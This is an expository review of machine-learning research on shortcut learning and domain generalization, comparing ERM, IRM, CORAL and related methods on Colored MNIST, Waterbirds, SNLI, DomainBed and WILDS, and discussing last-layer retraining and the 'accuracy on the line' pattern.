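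If this explanation is right, only part of the advantage of invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST comes from comparing environments. Another part comes from limiting the model's confidence, as the margin-control losses do.

IRM's advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds into two environments, one with twice as many minority pictures as the other, and used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 81.5% for ERM and 78.5% for IRM. With 10% label noise, it was 64.6% for ERM and 63.3% for IRM. They note that the reliability of the background differed by less than 2 percentage points between the environments, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST. The IRMv1 penalty on a shortcut grows with the square of that difference, so other things being equal, it would be less than a twenty-fifth as large on Waterbirds.

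### Adding an environment with reversed colours

In an appendix to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) changed the average reliability of colour while leaving the label noise at 25%, which tests the threshold from the other side. In one version they added a training environment where colour is right 70% of the time, and in another they added one where it is right only 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy in the original test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time. GroupDRO concentrates on the training environment with the highest loss.

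| Colour right in training | Average ρ | Rule predicted for ERM | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 0.70 | Colour | 26.5% | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 0.60 | Colour | 16.3% | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 0.27 | Digit | 52.6% | 51.7% | 71.4% |

With the reversed environment, the average $\rho$ falls well below the digit's $\gamma$ of 0.5, so ERM should reach 75% accuracy. Its accuracy was double that with the original two environments, but at 52.6% it was still about 22 points below the prediction.

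Memorisation could account for much of the shortfall. In the extreme case, a network memorises every training label and gives each new digit the label of the most similar training picture. Even if that picture always shows the same digit, its label is flipped a quarter of the time, and so is the test label. The two labels agree with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%, so the network loses 12.5 points without using colour at all.

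Salaudeen and Koyejo also tested on each of the other three environments, training on the rest each time. ERM reached 67.0% where colour was right 80% of the time, 64.2% where it was right 20% of the time, and 58.4% where it was right 90% of the time. The average training $\rho$ was between −0.27 and 0.27 in all of these tests, so the two-feature model predicts 75% accuracy in each. ERM did better when the test environment's colour correlation lay within the range of the training environments than when it lay outside. This fits earlier theory that Salaudeen and Koyejo cite, in which ERM can be the best available method if the test environment is a mixture of the training ones. But the average training correlation was also slightly weaker in the tests where ERM did better, so it is hard to tell which explains the difference.

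In the last row, IRM ties with ERM, but guessing would score 50%, and GroupDRO reached about 71% on the same data. IRM had not learned the digits well enough to use them. In the middle row, it beats ERM by 27 points, but its 43.8% accuracy is still below chance. All of these figures come from settings chosen with held-out data from the test environment. Choosing settings this way can favour a network that has learned little over one that has learned the wrong feature.

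A greyscale baseline makes this kind of failure visible. Comparing the 52.6% and 51.7% with the greyscale model's 73% in the original experiment shows that both methods needed help on this dataset. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that ERM did not need help.

### Hints in language inference

Colored MNIST is artificial, and the networks trained on it are small. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov asked whether IRM's advantage also holds in natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, usually by labelling the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. NLI datasets contain shortcuts. For example, hypotheses with negation words are often labelled as contradictions, so a model can guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

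They started with a toy version, in which the premise and the hypothesis are each a single letter, a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. They flipped a quarter of the training labels, then appended a letter to the hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. These are the same proportions as in Colored MNIST. At test time the labels were clean and the appended letter was always wrong.

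ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0.0% in the test, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100.0%. The two-feature model predicts almost exactly these figures. It probably fits much better here than on Colored MNIST because only eight inputs are possible, so the network has nothing to memorise, whereas every picture in MNIST is different.

Dranker and colleagues then ran experiments with BERT, a large pretrained language model, on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs written by people. They put one of three artificial tokens at the start of each hypothesis. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also trained a reference model on the same sentences without tokens.

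| Model | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 33% | Token never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Following the token alone | 80% | 33% | 0% |

ERM relied mostly on the sentences. Dranker and colleagues point out that a model without tokens is right about 90% of the time, while the token is right only about 80% of the time in training, so training gave ERM little incentive to depend on the token. When the token was always wrong, ERM scored about 10 points below the reference model, a similar model that cannot use the shortcut. This gap is the benchmark's headroom, the most a method could gain by ignoring the shortcut. IRM closed a little under half of it.

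In the two-feature model, ERM's predicted labels would not depend on the token here. In that model the stable feature is equally strong evidence in every example, but some sentence pairs are much clearer than others. The token can still decide the answer on a difficult pair, so the loss of accuracy grows gradually as the token becomes less reliable.

Natural shortcuts are harder to control, because no one can detach negation from the sentence that contains it. Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that saw only the shortcut, such as a model that reads only the hypothesis. They sorted examples into those where this model was confidently right, those where it was confidently wrong, and those where it was close to guessing. By sampling $m$, $n$ and $k$ examples from these groups, they could set two quantities:

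$$\text{strength}=\frac{m}{m+n},\qquad \text{prevalence}=\frac{m+n}{m+n+k}$$

Strength is how often the shortcut gives the right label when it is present, and prevalence is the share of examples in which it is present. In an environment of 1,000 examples with a strength of 90% and a prevalence of 50%, the shortcut would give the right label in 450 examples, give the wrong label in 50 and be absent from 500. In the experiments with artificial hints, prevalence was always 100%.

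IRM tended to beat ERM when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. When the shortcut was weak or rare, or the training set was small, IRM became less stable and ERM did better. IRM's gains on natural shortcuts were small even in favourable conditions, and its results with large pretrained models varied a lot between random seeds.

Prevalence matters partly because IRMv1's penalty squares each environment's slope. Suppose a shortcut appears in only a tenth of the examples and the model is well calibrated on the rest. Each slope is then a tenth as large as it would be if the shortcut appeared in every example, and the penalty is a hundredth as large. The reduction in loss from using the shortcut shrinks only to a tenth, so $\lambda$ would have to be ten times larger to discourage it. Small training sets make this harder, since IRM has to estimate slight differences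 between environments from fewer examples.

### When ERM and IRM share a solution

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that whether more data favours IRM depends on how the shortcut came to be correlated with the label.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments but the probability of each label given the whole input stays the same. ERM and IRM then approach the same solution as the amount of data grows. Ahuja and colleagues prove that they need similar amounts of data to reach it, so neither has a clear advantage.

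The situation is different if the label influences the shortcut, or if a hidden cause influences both. The probability of a label given the whole input can then change between environments, and ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models with enough training environments, IRM gets within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor, where $\epsilon$ is how much violation of the invariance constraint it tolerates. The number of examples required is

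$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal H_\Phi|}{\delta}$$

where $L'$ bounds the slope of the loss, $|\mathcal H_\Phi|$ is the number of representations under consideration and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving the distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which takes sixteen times as many examples. The number of training environments must also grow with the dimension of the input, and faster for polynomials of higher degree.

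Whether the shift in Colored MNIST is a covariate shift depends on how the labels and colours are generated. In the original, colour depends on the label after the flip, so it carries information about the label that the digit lacks, and that information changes between environments. Without label noise, the digit alone determines the label, which makes the shift a covariate shift and explains the tie at 97%. The shift is also a covariate shift if colour depends on the clean label and the flip comes afterwards. Colour then adds no information about the final label once the digit is known, so IRM's advantage over ERM should vanish with enough data.

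Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on the original Colored MNIST and three variants they built, one with covariate shift and two with hidden causes. The two methods performed similarly under covariate shift. On the other three datasets, IRM did much better, and ERM did poorly no matter how much data it had.

They note that many real datasets may resemble the covariate-shift version, because people label pictures by looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point and suggest it helps explain ERM's success on such tasks. But these results are weak evidence about small minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, where ERM can fail even though the bird determines the label.

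### A shortcut that passes IRMv1's test

The IRMv1 penalty measures only whether rescaling all the scores would lower the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could pass this test and still have a low training loss. Kamath and colleagues, whose example with low label noise appeared earlier, showed that one can.

Take the two-feature model with squared loss and a score of $aZ+bS$. The slope in environment $e$ is zero when

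$$a^2+b^2+2ab\,\gamma\rho_e=a\gamma+b\rho_e$$

For this to hold at two different values of $\rho_e$, the terms with $\rho_e$ have to cancel, so either $b=0$ or $a=\frac{1}{2\gamma}$. Apart from a score that is always zero, $b=0$ gives the invariant predictor, with $a=\gamma$. The alternative requires

$$b^2=\frac12-\frac{1}{4\gamma^2}$$

which has a solution that uses the shortcut whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. It satisfies the test in every possible environment, so adding more environments would not rule it out.

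In Kamath and colleagues' example, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and the alternative has $a=0.625$ and $b=0.33$. Its training loss is 0.16, against 0.18 for the invariant predictor, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective however large $\lambda$ is. This predictor has the test loss of 0.38 mentioned earlier. ERM gives the shortcut a weight of only 0.25.

The alternative passes because its errors cancel. In the environment with $\rho=0.6$, it gives 0.29 when the features disagree, where the best score is 0.38, and 0.96 when they agree, where the best score is 0.95. The agreeing examples are more common and have larger scores, so their smaller error exactly offsets the larger one. The full IRM constraint, which lets the classifier treat each score separately, would rule out this predictor because the best score when the features disagree is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other.

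On the original Colored MNIST, $\gamma$ is only 0.5, so this solution does not exist. It appears once label noise falls below about 15%, which is coincidentally also the level below which ERM should stop following colour. The original dataset, which made IRM well known, is therefore noisy enough that ERM fails and IRMv1 avoids this particular failure.

The problem in Kamath and colleagues' example would not show up in accuracy. IRMv1 still gives the digit more weight than colour, so its accuracy is 90%, matching ERM and the ideal invariant predictor.

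## Why standard training matched specialised methods on DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for generalising to unseen environments, and most papers reported an improvement over earlier work. The papers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package that runs every method under the same conditions, and found that standard training (ERM) did about as well as the methods designed to improve on it.

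### How DomainBed compares methods

The first version of their paper, from July 2020, covered nine algorithms. The figures below come from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2021, which covers fourteen algorithms and required training 58,000 models.

DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into domains (environments). Two of them alter handwritten digits. Colored MNIST changes how colour relates to the label, and Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by up to 75 degrees. VLCS combines four photograph collections. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home shows 65 kinds in four styles. Terra Incognita uses images from four of Beery and colleagues' wildlife camera locations. DomainNet, the largest, has about 587,000 images in six styles.

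As usual, each experiment leaves out one domain for testing. For all but the digits, every method starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and then adjusts the whole network (fine-tuning). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and chose among them in three ways:

1. **Training-domain validation** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains.
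2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains each combination several times, each time without one of the training domains, and measures accuracy on the missing one. The combination with the highest average is then trained again on all the training domains.
3. **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown.

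"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeated its entire study three times with new randomly chosen hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. Its standard errors therefore include variation due to luck in tuning, which many earlier papers had ignored.

### The scores

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors, under training-domain validation. CORAL, which had the highest average, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features.

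| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
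| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

IRM's average is 1.2 points below ERM's, and DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of those points. The paper gives no standard errors for the averages, but if the errors on different datasets are independent, the averages have standard errors of about 0.3 points for ERM and 0.2 for CORAL. CORAL's lead of 0.9 points would then be nearly three standard errors. However, three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the error, and CORAL was the best of thirteen competitors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

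"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also states that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. This was true of the first version, but in the 2021 version CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%). CORAL also came first under the other two rules, so it may have a small real advantage.

ERM's scores have barely changed since. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8 ± 0.8 on PACS, with CORAL at 83.5 ± 0.4 and IRM at 81.1 ± 0.5. Fishr, which matches how gradients vary across domains, scores somewhat higher, at 85.5 ± 0.2. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on motion-sensor data. In one of its two test settings, no alternative significantly beat ERM and several did significantly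 worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM.

Some newer methods beat ERM by a clear margin. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 47.8% for ERM on Terra Incognita, 52.9% for the best earlier method and 53.7% for its own. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), ensembles and networks made by averaging the weights of several others generally outperform ERM on these benchmarks, although they require training many models. Neither ensembling nor weight averaging compares environments, so their better results provide little evidence about invariant learning.

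### The selection rule can hide a difference

Training-domain validation had a large effect on results for Colored MNIST, where reversing the colours makes the shortcut harmful. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three test domains and includes V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
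| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 40.3 ± 4.2 | 36.9 ± 0.3 |
| Test-domain | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |

IRM leads ERM by half a point in the first row and by ten points in the last, although the search covered the same range of settings.

When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, a network that follows colour scores about 85% on held-out pictures from the training domains, while one that follows the digit scores at most 75%. Anyone who chooses by training-domain accuracy will therefore choose the network that follows colour, even if IRM has produced one that follows the digit. ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 10% on the reversed domain, as a network that follows colour would.

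The search probably included suitable settings for IRM. By the earlier calculation, IRM's penalty weight must exceed about 19 for the digit model to have the lower training objective. DomainBed draws this weight from between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 12 of every 20 draws should be large enough.

The averages also include two test domains where there was little room to improve on ERM. In those experiments the training data includes the reversed domain, so colour predicts the label correctly only about half the time. The two-feature model predicts that ERM will follow the digit and reach 75%, and ERM reached 71.7% and 72.9%. If those accuracies stay about the same under test-domain validation, the averages imply roughly 29% for ERM and 57% for IRM on the reversed domain.

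Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different problem, because it can favour settings under which the network learns very little. Suppose the training data contain one ordinary domain and the reversed one. Each trial run then trains on one and validates on the other, where following colour gives 20% accuracy or less, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. ERM's average of 36.7% matches the average of 50% on two domains and 10% on the third.

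A high average can be misleading too. Under training-domain validation, adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) had the highest average accuracy on Colored MNIST, at 56.2%. ARM gives the network a learned summary of the current domain along with each picture, and its advantage came from using colour more effectively. It scored 82.0% where colour was right 90% of the time, which is more than any network could achieve from the digit alone, and 10.2% on the reversed domain.

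Reserving a separate environment for choosing settings is a less extreme remedy than looking at the test domain. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this with intensive-care records in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. In one experiment they added an artificial feature that was wrong for 90% of the test patients, but for only 10%, 30% or 50% of the training patients on average. In the validation environment it was right half the time, so it didn't help. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule would score 50% in such an environment and the digit rule 75%, so the digit rule would be chosen instead. But the researcher has to know in advance which relation may break.

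### Better tuning and larger networks

Careful tuning explains part of ERM's strong showing. On the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare their ERM with published results, it averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best earlier method on each. But their ERM also used a larger network than some of the earlier papers, which used ResNet-18. When they trained ERM with ResNet-18, its average across all seven datasets fell by 3.7 points. Excluding the two digit datasets, which use a different network, it fell by about 5 points, several times the largest lead any competitor had over ERM in the main results.

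Some of the agreement between methods also comes from the hyperparameter search. Many of the alternatives add a penalty to ERM, and the penalty can be weak enough to have almost no effect. If training-domain validation favours those settings, the benchmark compares ERM with something close to ERM. A tie then shows that tuning did not favour a stronger penalty, which is a fair result for a complete method but weaker evidence about the objective itself.

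### What pretraining contributes

ImageNet pretraining can make the stable feature easier to learn than the shortcut, as the earlier experiment with dark cats and light dogs showed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a pretrained network's original ImageNet accuracy is what most influences its accuracy in new domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels, because pretraining with labels can leak information about the test.

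Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* with a CLIP model, which had learned to match images with captions using about 400 million examples from the web. Such a model can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. The table shows average accuracy on the five larger DomainBed datasets. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training.

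| Model | All pictures | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CORAL and ERM still tie, but both do worse than the model they started from. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets, by almost 12 points on PACS, and raised it only on Terra Incognita. So pretraining does not explain ERM's performance simply by making the network better. It matters how much of that pretraining survives. (These figures have no error bars, and Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of a new search, so small differences mean little.)

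The last two columns separate pictures by how well CLIP matched them to the right class name before fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues discarded the pictures with the lowest scores, many of which were mislabelled, and those with the highest, which often contained the class name as text. CLIPood's accuracy falls by 28 points between the well-aligned and poorly aligned pictures. They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned before fine-tuning. But some of the fall must have another cause, because the model trained on all domains also loses 15 points. Poorly aligned pictures often show small objects in busy scenes, which are probably harder for any model.

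The gap between ERM and the model trained on all domains also doesn't measure headroom in the sense used here. On Terra Incognita, that model scores 92.4% and ERM scores 39.0%, but that model has seen pictures from the test camera. It can learn which animals usually appear against that camera's background, so it may be using a shortcut that ERM could not have learned.

### Features that are encoded but not used

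A network can encode the right information and still give the wrong label. Suppose its last hidden layer produces one number for the animal, $a$, and one for the landscape, $l$, each +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". If the final linear layer computes $0.5a+l$, a cow on sand scores −0.5 and the network labels it a camel, because the landscape has more weight. A simple classifier could still recover the animal from the hidden layer, so changing the final layer to $a$ alone would correct the error without changing any features. If the hidden layer did not encode the animal, no change to the final layer could help.

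Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, used this distinction to find out where ERM fails. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with ERM on DomainBed's training domains, then retrained only the final layer on pictures from both the training and test domains. They call this "cheating" because the test domain is normally unavailable, though they scored the network on pictures not used for retraining. For comparison, they trained an entire network on all the domains.

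The cheating final layer improved on the best existing results by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the fully retrained network, though the gap was about 5 points on a few domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried the same final layer on a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned with ERM, and it did not reliably do well. ERM had therefore contributed useful features, and the success did not come only from having thousands of features to choose from.

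This suggests that ERM's main problem on DomainBed is how the final layer combines its features, but it does not show that those features are stable. A final layer trained on the test domain can also use that domain's own shortcuts, such as a camera's background. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that features can be sufficient for good accuracy without corresponding to anything meaningful.

Their proposed method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), trains only the final layer and needs no pictures from the test domain. With $x$ now standing for the frozen features, and $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for their mean and covariance in environment $e$, it solves

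$$\min_\beta\ \sum_e \mathbb E_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1$$

Multiplying the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives them the same spread in every environment. The constraint makes the classifier assign equal probability to all $k$ classes when given an environment's average features, so a domain's overall style cannot favour one label. DARE matched or outperformed earlier methods. Several invariant-learning methods that had done worse than ERM when training whole networks also outperformed it when they trained only the final layer.

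*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) offers only weak evidence that fine-tuning lets standard training (ERM) match a specialised method. The paper reports that its method led on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home by 2 to 4 points on average with a frozen ResNet-18. After fine-tuning of the whole network, with PACS photographs as the test domain, the method scored 95.0%, against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are the easiest PACS domain for a network trained on ImageNet, and the method had little lead to lose there. Fine-tuning raised every method's score on photographs by at least a point, so with the frozen network the new method was at most 0.8 points ahead of ERM's 93.2%. Sketches would be a better test of whether the advantage disappears, because ERM scored only 37.6% on them with the frozen network.

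### Retraining the last layer without the shortcut

When the shortcut is known, as in Waterbirds, retraining can target it directly. Researchers can train a network with ERM on the usual pictures, freeze its features, and refit the final layer on a smaller set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. In this set, the background doesn't help predict the label, so the new layer should rely on the bird if the features encode it. Ye and colleagues found that ERM's features are less useful for this when the stable feature is noisier than the shortcut.

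In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this technique, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), to datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. The measure differs between rows, but higher is always better.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRM | ERM features, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
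| Camelyon17 (tumours), accuracy | 74.3 ± 6.0 | 75.7 ± 7.4 | 95.1 ± 2.0 |
| CivilComments (toxicity), worst group | 55.5 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 1.0 | 77.3 ± 0.5 |
| FMoW (land use), worst group | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 1.1 | 42.0 ± 1.9 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), macro F1 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 0.2 |
| Amazon (reviews), 10th-percentile accuracy | 51.1 ± 0.6 | 52.0 ± 0.0 | 48.0 ± 0.0 |

On Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments, the features learned by ERM contained much more useful information than its final layer used. IRM only tied with ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, even though a better final layer existed for the same features. On CivilComments, IRM achieved about 60% of the improvement that came from refitting the final layer. IRM was at a disadvantage in this comparison because refitting uses extra data from outside the training distribution, and for Camelyon17 some of that data came from the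 test environment. On iWildCam and Amazon, refitting lowered the scores, which could mean that either the features or the extra data were inadequate.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the environment from ERM's features on CivilComments, and it reached 82.2%. The features encoded the shortcut as well as the information needed to classify the comments. Finding a shortcut in a network's features is therefore not evidence that the network's output depends on it.

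### When the stable feature was never learned

Retraining the output works only if ERM has already learned the stable feature. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a small convolutional network trained on data much like that of the two-feature model, ERM learns both features, and learns the shortcut faster when the shortcut is more predictive on average in training. The same threshold determines which feature the two-feature classifier follows.

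Chen and colleagues then add IRMv1's penalty. If the penalty is strong from the beginning, the network learns neither feature, because a network with near-zero outputs has a near-zero penalty. If ERM has already learned both features, the next IRMv1 update strengthens the stable feature and weakens the shortcut. But if ERM has learned the shortcut and hardly any of the stable feature, the next update weakens the stable feature further. They conclude that invariant objectives rarely learn new features and depend on those ERM has already learned.

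The proofs about IRMv1 after ERM training cover only a single update in a network with linear units, so they do not show what happens over a longer run. The main experiments do not show this either, because Chen and colleagues froze the features before applying IRMv1, so the network could not learn new ones. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 59.8 ± 4.5% with frozen ERM features and 67.3 ± 1.0% when the whole network could keep changing. The network may therefore have learned something useful after the ERM stage.

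Better features did help. Chen and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the training examples that the network gets wrong, trains it to do better on them, and tries to preserve what it has already learned. When the resulting features were frozen, IRMv1 reached 70.6 ± 0.7%, close to the 72.0% of their reference model. A tie between ERM and IRM on a benchmark could therefore reflect a shortage of features, a failure to choose between those features, or both. Refitting the final layer on data without the shortcut helps distinguish these explanations.

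### How much the tie supports using ERM

ERM's record is strong evidence for choosing it as a training method. Under DomainBed's training-domain validation, which uses only information a practitioner would have, no alternative beat ERM by as much as one point on average. ERM also needs no environment labels and has fewer settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for seven alternatives on chest X-rays from four sources, and the motion-sensor results were similar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend ERM as a safe choice, or CORAL for its slightly higher average.

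This supports ERM as the default over the invariance penalties in these comparisons. It is a weaker argument against weight averaging or methods that preserve pretraining, which have since done better. The case for ERM also depends on the shortcut being weak. Zhang and colleagues found small gains over ERM in intensive-care data when they introduced a strong shortcut. IRM's gain on CivilComments was 13 points.

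DomainBed's scores do not show whether ERM avoids shortcuts, because no one changed the shortcut in a picture while keeping the object the same. On the reversed Colored MNIST domain, ERM, IRM and CORAL tied at about 10%, and the way the dataset was built shows that all three followed colour. On PACS, ERM and CORAL tied at about 86%, but their networks may have recognised the objects or followed shortcuts that still worked in the test domain.

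## Test sets on which the shortcut still helps

Editing the PACS pictures would show what ERM and CORAL relied on. An easier but less direct approach is to train many models and compare their accuracy on familiar (ID) and unfamiliar (OOD) data. If a shortcut helps on ID data and hurts on OOD data, the models that rely on it most should tend to have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. On most benchmarks, researchers have instead found that models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy.

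### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on data from elsewhere against its accuracy on new data from its training source. Both axes used the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This function turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a gain from 97% to 98% moves a point further than a gain from 60% to 61%.

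On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a rising straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
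| FMoW (land use) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models often lost accuracy on the new data, but the loss was predictable from their accuracy on the original data. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, and hardly ever off it.

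ID and OOD accuracy were not always strongly correlated. On Camelyon17, where the test pictures come from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the $R^2$ between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many readers took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. These readers reasoned that if such shortcuts were common, some models would gain ID accuracy by using them and fall below the others on OOD data. Miller and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy on the shifts where the line holds.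 They left open whether this is the only or best way to improve OOD accuracy.

### Why a random shift produces a line

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which the line has to appear. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the two class centres by $\alpha$, adds a step of size $\beta$ in a random direction, and multiplies the noise by $c$. For a linear classifier that does not depend on the random direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

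$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{c\,\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any fixed classifier's weights. This leaves a line of slope $\alpha/c$. With the simulation's values of $\alpha=0.7$ and $c=1$, a model with 95% accuracy on ID data should have 87.5% accuracy on OOD data, and one with 80% should fall to about 72%.

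In this model, a shortcut cannot become harmful. Apart from the random step, every feature that helps in training loses the same share of its strength, so a classifier gains nothing by relying on one rather than another. By contrast, a shift that puts cows on beaches makes the landscape a weaker cue without affecting the animal's shape, and it moves the data in a direction that many trained models use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Reversing a shortcut shifts the data in a similar way without an adversary.

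### When a shift exposes the shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line reflects the choice of test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) had already stated one such condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. In the test data, the shortcut must have either a reversed correlation with the label or a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio.

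A simplified calculation, separate from their proof, gives both parts of this condition and a figure for "sufficiently". In it, the stable feature $Z$ equals $\mu Y$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the shortcut $S$ equals $\nu Y$ plus independent noise of the same size. This makes $\mu$ and $\nu$ the features' signal-to-noise ratios. Only $\nu$ changes in the test data, to $\nu'$.

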